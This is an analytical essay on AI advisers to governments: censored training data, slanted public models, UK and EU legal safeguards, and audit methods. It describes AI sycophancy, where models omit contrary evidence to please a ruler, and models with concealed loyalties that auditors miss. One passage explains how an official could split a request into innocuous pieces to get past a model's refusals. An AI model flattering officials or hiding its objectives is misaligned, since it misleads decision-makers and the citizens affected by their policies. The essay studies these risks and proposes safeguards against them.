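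According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social media platform Weibo and a real tool, from a Chinese company, that scores posts for political sensitivity. Adding more data from censored platforms hardly improved the AI's accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors didn't control, improved it significantly. This matches the harvest example, where the problem was dishonest reports rather than too few reports.

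Censorship also affects what a system learns political words mean. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two sets of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them. One set came from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, and the other from the Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets linked democracy, freedom and collective action to very different adjectives. If a ministry used the Baidu set to judge whether online comments about elections were positive or negative, the censors' preferences could influence the result.

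During the 2022 protests in China, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, demonstrators exposed a blind spot in censorship by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for censors to find. A stricter filter can catch more unexpected content, but it also removes more harmless posts and can provoke a backlash. The article argues that Chinese authorities therefore swing between tightening controls at sensitive moments and suddenly loosening them.

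Yang's experiments measured how well AI can censor, not how well it can advise. Extending the results to advice is reasonable, because a model asked what people think of a pension reform would be missing the same complaints. But nobody has shown that a ruler made a particular mistake because an AI system had learned from censored text.

A regime may also survive with a poor picture of public opinion. A commenter on Farrell's post pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, relying on local officials and informants for information. Some kinds of AI don't depend on what people are willing to say. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest in China led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. A camera can record who attended a protest even if none of them wrote about it. Bad data therefore seems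 more likely to cause poor policies and unpleasant surprises than to bring down a government by itself.

### Advice that agrees with the ruler

Even a model trained on good data can be a poor adviser if it tends to agree with its user, which is called sycophancy. Post-training encourages this because people often rank answers higher when they support their views. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares the result to the court of the Qin, China's first imperial dynasty. In its example, a policymaker asks about a strategy he already favours. The model infers his preference from the question and leaves out the evidence against it, so the answer looks like objective confirmation.

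An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests that the danger may be smaller than this. Participants said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary AI model. Its advice disproportionately favored their first inclination, yet on average the conversation made their choices less extreme. Perhaps the advice still included facts or options they hadn't considered.

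Unlike the participants, a ruler has power over the model's developers, and those who fear him may train it to agree with him far more than an ordinary chatbot would.

Egorov and Sonin study a theoretical AI adviser that balances accuracy against pleasing the person it advises. People who understand this can correct for the predictable part of the slant, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser. Suppose a model always adds two points to its estimate of economic growth. A president who knows this can subtract two. But if the model instead gives 5% whether real growth is 1%, 3% or 5%, he can't tell which of the three is true.

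### One model for the public and another for the ruler

A regime could try to avoid these problems by giving the public a slanted model and keeping an unslanted one for itself. The slanted copy would be easy to make. Fisher and colleagues made three chatbots with different politics from one model by changing its instructions. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from the United States, Europe, Russia and China, and found that a simple authoritarian system prompt strongly increased authoritarian tendencies in all but two. Other research found that political system prompts had little effect on most models, so a regime would have to test whether its prompt worked on the model it chose. It could also retrain the public copy.

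Removing a slant is harder than adding one. If a model learned its slant from censored text, deleting a system prompt won't restore what the text left out. The regime would do better to start with a relatively unslanted model, perhaps a foreign one with open weights, and slant only the public's copy.

The private model would still need accurate information about the country. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) that text from open societies can make an authoritarian government's censorship AI more effective, and the same text could help a private adviser. But Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, notes that people on Chinese platforms use slang and coded references that rarely appear abroad, and cites research in which foreign data didn't fully make up for missing domestic data. Foreign text also contains little about a given district's harvest or hospital.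 For that, the ruler would need surveys that people could answer without fear, or sources that local officials can't alter, such as satellite images of the fields.

The public model's slant could also spread to the private one. If local officials used the slanted chatbot to write their reports, its wording and omissions would reach the ministries, and the private model would learn from them. Giving those officials the unslanted model would reduce this problem, but each additional user could leak its answers. A leak would be especially embarrassing for a government that had cited the public model as impartial, since anyone could compare the two models' answers on the same policy.

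The ruler would then have to tolerate the private model's answers. An aide who expects punishment for bringing bad news can reword the question, choose the mildest of several answers or quietly add an instruction to be optimistic. The ruler could check by having the model make forecasts that aides can't edit and comparing them with what happened. That would work for grain or tax revenue, but the ruler may not get a second chance to learn from a wrong forecast about a war or an uprising.

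Some authoritarian governments already separate what they know from what the public hears. Farrell describes petition systems that bring complaints to the authorities and opinion polls that only officials may read. Governments use special models such as Claude Gov, but Anthropic didn't make Claude Gov to give officials a more honest account than the public gets. It is unclear whether any government deliberately runs an unslanted language model for itself and a slanted one for its citizens, and a government that did would have good reason to hide it.

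To avoid the cost of a second model, a government could ban a foreign chatbot, as China has done with ChatGPT, but let a few analysts use it. The analysts would probably get less favourable answers about their government if they asked in English rather than in the national language.

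## What courts, auditors, developers and citizens can check

If a ruler's private model leaked, people could compare its answers with those of the public one. Other checks on decisions that a government attributes to AI are more ordinary. A court can ask whether an official had good reason to rely on the system, an auditor can repeat the official's question, and a citizen can put the same question to a different chatbot. A developer can train its model to refuse some requests. Each check protects a different point between the training data and the final decision, but a determined government could get round most of them.

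### British law and the official who signs

Suppose a British council uses an AI system to decide who gets housing support. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has applied if no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The council must tell applicants about the decision and let them make their case, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The previous law generally banned such automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new approach as more permissive and based on safeguards.

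A housing officer might review the system's recommendation and sign it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that Article 22C doesn't apply if the officer's involvement is meaningful, even if the recommendation strongly influenced the result. The applicant then loses the four specific safeguards in the situation where a council would say that AI only advised it. She may still have other protections, because many decisions outside these rules carry duties of human review and transparency under other laws, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in Britain.

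Whether a decision counts as solely automated therefore depends on whether human involvement is "meaningful". In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects the reviewer to understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer must do this for every decision before it takes effect. Checking a sample or entering the facts into the system isn't enough. By that standard, Australia's aged-care tool would probably count as solely automated, because neither the assessor nor the delegate can change the funding level.

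A council could satisfy this guidance on paper by giving the officer full authority to reject recommendations, while also giving her 80 files a day and a manager who questions every rejection. A government could also change the test itself, because *Rights of the data subject*, the relevant chapter of the law, lets a minister define by regulation which cases have meaningful human involvement, if Parliament approves. The guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that law enforcement bodies can also set the safeguards aside for reasons such as national security, as long as a person properly reconsiders the decision soon afterwards.

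Huq argues that an older duty could fill the gap. In a 1976 case, a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils. It had little time to choose the next intake, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to introduce comprehensive schools instead. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and the education secretary hadn't found out whether it could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

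Huq would apply this duty to AI advice. An authority that relied on an AI system would have to inquire whether the system was suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case, and the more it relied on the system, the more it would have to inquire. A health minister might have to find out whether anyone had tested her forecasting system on small rural hospitals. If she had asked it only which of three hospitals to close, a court could also consider whether she had asked the right question.

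The Tameside duty is broader than Article 22C in that it also covers general policies. The Tameside case was about a policy for a whole district's schools. Article 22C protects a person against a decision about that person, so it wouldn't cover the closure of a hospital.

However, the duty is not very demanding, because the authority chooses what to investigate and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can cope, because evidence of a system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it would be irrational. A minister who asked nothing about the system would then fail the test, but one who commissioned a short,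 favourable report from the company that sold it might still pass. Craig's stricter review would therefore offer more protection against a government acting in bad faith.

A government could also leave officials little to inquire about by limiting their discretion. The Court of Appeal has said that relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion. Officials would have little discretion if Parliament wrote the system's method into law and required them to follow the result, as Australia's aged-care rules do. The duty also requires a minister to inform herself but not the public, so someone outside the ministry would have to discover that AI had influenced the decision and then pay for a lawsuit.

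### The European Union's rules

The EU's data protection law still bans decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions such as when the person explicitly consents. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned in February that the European Commission wanted to move away from this ban. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's change.

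The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22C because it also covers recommendations. Its *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system seriously affects them. Even if an officer made the decision, a housing applicant could ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. However, national or EU law can create exceptions, and an office could reply with a standard letter that technically answers both questions.

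The Act also protects the officer's power to disagree. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and reject its output. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between the system's provider and the organisation that uses it. A provider can add a button for rejecting the advice and a warning about relying on it too much, but it can do little for officers like those at ICE, who knew that a supervisor would probably overrule them.

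The European Commission's *Article 27*, in the version online in May 2026, requires a public body to assess the risks to people's rights before it first uses a high-risk system. The public body sends the results to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that supervises products. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the same regulator. A government that wanted to keep the documents from them could therefore try to take control of that one office or understaff it.

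Most of this protection has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties for uses such as judging benefit claims until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation, though in a different chapter of the Act, covers only systems on the high-risk list, and the rules for that list start on the same date. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A ministry that installed a system in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

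The definition of high-risk leaves a larger gap. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that judges whether a person is eligible for public assistance. The 2026 amendments added no high-risk uses, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A model that advises a finance minister to cut the whole housing budget doesn't judge anyone's eligibility, so it probably falls outside these rules. 100,000 people could then lose money through the cut without being able to demand the explanation that a single refused applicant could.

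### What a government would have to publish

For budgets and other general policies, outsiders need the government to publish how it obtained the recommendation. Governments have a poor record of disclosing even simpler systems. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) reports that the Netherlands' public register listed only 5% of reported government AI systems, and that Britain's register remained sparse years after its launch. France's family benefits agency at first refused to release the code it used to score claimants, arguing that this would "give fraudsters the keys". The Dutch government kept secret the indicators used in SyRI, a fraud detection system, until a court struck the system down in 2020, partly because it was so opaque.

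The risk of fraud is a reasonable argument for secrecy when a system decides whom to investigate. It is a much weaker reason to hide how a ministry compared two budgets, because knowing how ministers chose a budget doesn't help citizens cheat.

Suppose a finance minister announces that AI recommended freezing pensions to close a budget gap of 2 billion. Parliament then makes the ministry publish the details.

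| What the ministry publishes | What it contains | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Which spending cut would best close the gap? | Ask again, allowing tax rises |
| The goal | The fastest growth over two years | Use ten years, or add a limit on poverty among pensioners |
| The data | The ministry's forecast of pension costs | Use the central bank's forecast instead |
| The model | The exact version and its settings | Repeat the question 50 times and count the answers |
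| The system prompt | An instruction to assume that tax rises reduce growth | Remove the instruction and compare |
| The rejected outputs | None, because the ministry claims to have asked only once | Estimate how likely one attempt was to give this answer |

An economist asks the model the ministry's question 50 times, and it recommends the pension freeze only 4 times. If the ministry really asked once, it had about an 8% chance of getting that answer. If it secretly asked 20 times and kept the answer it wanted, its chance was about 81% (1 − 0.92^20), assuming the attempts were independent. The published recommendation is therefore about ten times as likely if the ministry asked 20 times as if it asked once. This gives parliament a good reason to demand the records, though it isn't proof, since the ministry may have been lucky and 50 repeats give only a rough estimate.

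A more careful ministry would search for a wording that makes the model recommend the freeze almost every time. Auditors could not detect this by repeating the same prompt, but they might by removing parts of it. Suppose the model recommends the freeze in 48 of 50 attempts with the full system prompt, but in only 9 of 50 without the sentence about taxes. The recommendation would then depend mainly on an assumption that the ministry wrote into the prompt, and Parliament could ask economists whether that assumption is true.

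The ministry could still test different wordings on a private account, then use the official system once, with the wording that gets the answer it wants. Its published record would be complete but misleading. The supplier could send every official query to the national audit office, but this wouldn't capture queries from an adviser's own phone. It would be better to let the audit office and the opposition each write their own version of the question and put it to the same model on the same day, because the ministry couldn't test their wordings in advance.

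These tests also need the model to remain available. If the company withdraws the version a ministry used a few months later, nobody can repeat the question. The ministry could avoid this by using a model with open weights and depositing a copy with the audit office. But repeating the question wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty if the model gave the same slanted answer however the question was worded, and auditors who look for concealed objectives often miss them.

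People also need a way to act on what they find. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) suggests that organisations publish the principles their systems follow and a log of changes, and send people short letters explaining decisions that have serious consequences. He also wants impartial reviewers who can correct the rule as well as the individual result. For example, if one widow won an appeal because a pension formula treated widows unfairly, the formula should be fixed for all of them.

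### Several models and several suppliers

Parliament's budget office could also put the finance minister's question to models from other companies. This offers some protection against a slant that one owner or developer has introduced. But the models are rarely independent of one another, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

Suppose each of three models endorses 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three will endorse a good policy 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and a bad one 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so a good policy is 64 times as likely as a bad one to get all three endorsements. If the models always give the same answer because they learned from the same text, a good policy is only 4 times as likely to get all three, the same ratio as with a single model.

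Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit. Suppose the models share a single answer half the time and answer independently the other half. The chance of three endorsements is then:

- Good policy: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 65.6%
- Bad policy: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 10.4%

Three endorsements are now only about six times as likely for a good policy as for a bad one. The actual degree of dependence between models is unknown, but there are good reasons to expect some. Several American companies' models could complete phrases from Chinese state media, and the training collections that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned in similar directions. If a minister in Turkmenistan asked three American chatbots about his irrigation policy in Turkmen, all three might praise it because they had learned from the same government articles.

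The budget office would learn more if the models disagreed. If one model's answer advised against the pension freeze on the grounds that pensioners would spend less in local shops, an economist could check that claim. The office could make the answers more independent by asking in another language, including a model from another country, and getting a forecast from people who hadn't seen the models' answers.

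Buying from several suppliers also makes it harder for one company to influence the whole state, especially if the finance ministry, parliament and the opposition use different models. But a government can undermine this safeguard by consulting five models and citing only the one that supports its decision. To prevent this, it would have to name the models before asking and publish every answer. A government can also impose the same rules on every supplier. All the chatbots on China's register had to pass the same political test, so ten of them could agree with the Chinese government without providing independent support for its position.

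### Rules written by the developer

Developers can act earlier, by training models to refuse to help anyone take or keep power illegitimately. Forethought argues, in discussing coups, that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. If AI replaces those people, a model's refusals could preserve part of that check.

The wording of such a rule matters a great deal. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024), Anthropic's early principles for Claude instructed the model to reconsider answers that were harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, among other things. A ban on illegal help might stop a general planning a coup, but it would do less against a president who had already changed the law to let himself postpone elections.

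A rule about legitimacy could cover that president too, but it would be harder for a model to apply. Postponing an election can be justified, for example during an invasion, if the constitution allows it and parliament agrees, but the model may have only the official's word that these conditions hold. An official could also divide the work into requests that wouldn't look suspicious separately, asking in one conversation for historical examples of postponed elections and in another for a routine notice to polling staff.

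If an AI model refuses a government's request, the government could switch to a more willing supplier, retrain an open model, or pressure the company, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic. Having many suppliers makes switching easier, which weakens refusal as a safeguard, but it also protects against a slant from any one supplier.

Critics also object that a private company would be judging who may hold power. Suppose two candidates claim to have won a close election abroad, and a model helps one candidate's lawyers but refuses to help the other's. Its developer would have taken a side in a country where nobody elected it. Abiri argues that when a company writes the principles a model follows, it asks the public to trust it with political choices they have no democratic way to influence. In a later article, he compares this with Meta's Oversight Board. Good procedures can make a company's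 use of power less arbitrary, but they don't justify its having that power.

A refusal matters less while the candidate has good alternatives, as with military suppliers. Developers could also reduce the problem by banning particular acts, such as falsifying a vote count or inventing a forecast, whoever asks for them. A model could follow such a rule without deciding who deserves to govern. The rule would miss some abuses of power, but people with opposing politics could accept it and check whether the company applied it evenly.

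### A constitution written by the public

Abiri proposes instead that citizens write the principles, drafting a constitution for AI through public hearings, citizen assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require developers, or give them strong incentives, to use this constitution when training every frontier model (one of the most capable available) that operates in the country. The constitution would apply to private companies as well as the state, and the plan includes special AI courts.

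In the pension example, an assembly might decide that a model must warn an official when the evidence doesn't support the policy she wants it to defend. If the finance ministry then claimed the evidence was merely uncertain, a court independent of both the ministry and the developer would be well placed to settle what the principle required.

Abiri presents the proposal as a thought experiment that rests on two unproven premises: that AI will transform who has power in society, and that training a model on written principles works as its developers claim. He also accepts that public principles don't explain a particular answer, so voters could read the rule about evidence and still not know why the model recommended the freeze.

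The plan would improve input legitimacy, because people would have a say in the values behind the advice. But a government could use the same legal power to put its own values into every model. China already requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A government that wanted to look more democratic could choose the members of an assembly, limit what they discussed and write the final text itself. A single constitution would also make all the models more alike, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that their advice was right.

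Abiri's account of legitimacy doesn't fully guard against this, because he uses the word descriptively, to mean that people accept an authority. A well-staged assembly could win that acceptance without giving anyone real influence. It would be safer for the constitution only to restrict those in power, for example by banning secret changes to a model that officials consult, and to leave out political opinions.

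### Where courts and the press are not free

Many of these safeguards depend on somebody being able to defy the government without being punished.

| Safeguard | Does it need independent courts? | Does it need a free press or opposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22C and the Tameside duty | Yes, because a judge must be willing to rule against the government | Partly, because people must first learn that AI was involved |
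| The EU's duties on high-risk systems | Yes, along with independent regulators | Partly, to expose regulators who don't act |
| Publishing the question, prompt and outputs | Yes, to punish false or missing records | Yes, to run the tests and report the results |
| Comparing several models | No, if people can reach models the government doesn't control | Partly, to spread the results |
| A developer's refusals | Not for a foreign company beyond the government's reach | Partly, to show whether the company keeps its promise |
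| A public constitution for AI | Yes, to enforce it against the government | Yes, for citizens to debate it freely |

Independent courts may not give an answer either. Albania's Constitutional Court never decided whether the government could call Diella a minister, because it rejected the case on other grounds.

Foreign researchers can do some of the checking when domestic institutions can't. They found the slant in Chinese chatbots by asking them questions, without the Chinese government's help, and an exiled newspaper could test a minister's published question in the same way. Neither could find the answers the minister had thrown away. A citizen inside the country could ask a foreign chatbot, preferably in English, to argue against the minister's policy, but the government could block the chatbot or arrest her for sharing what it wrote.
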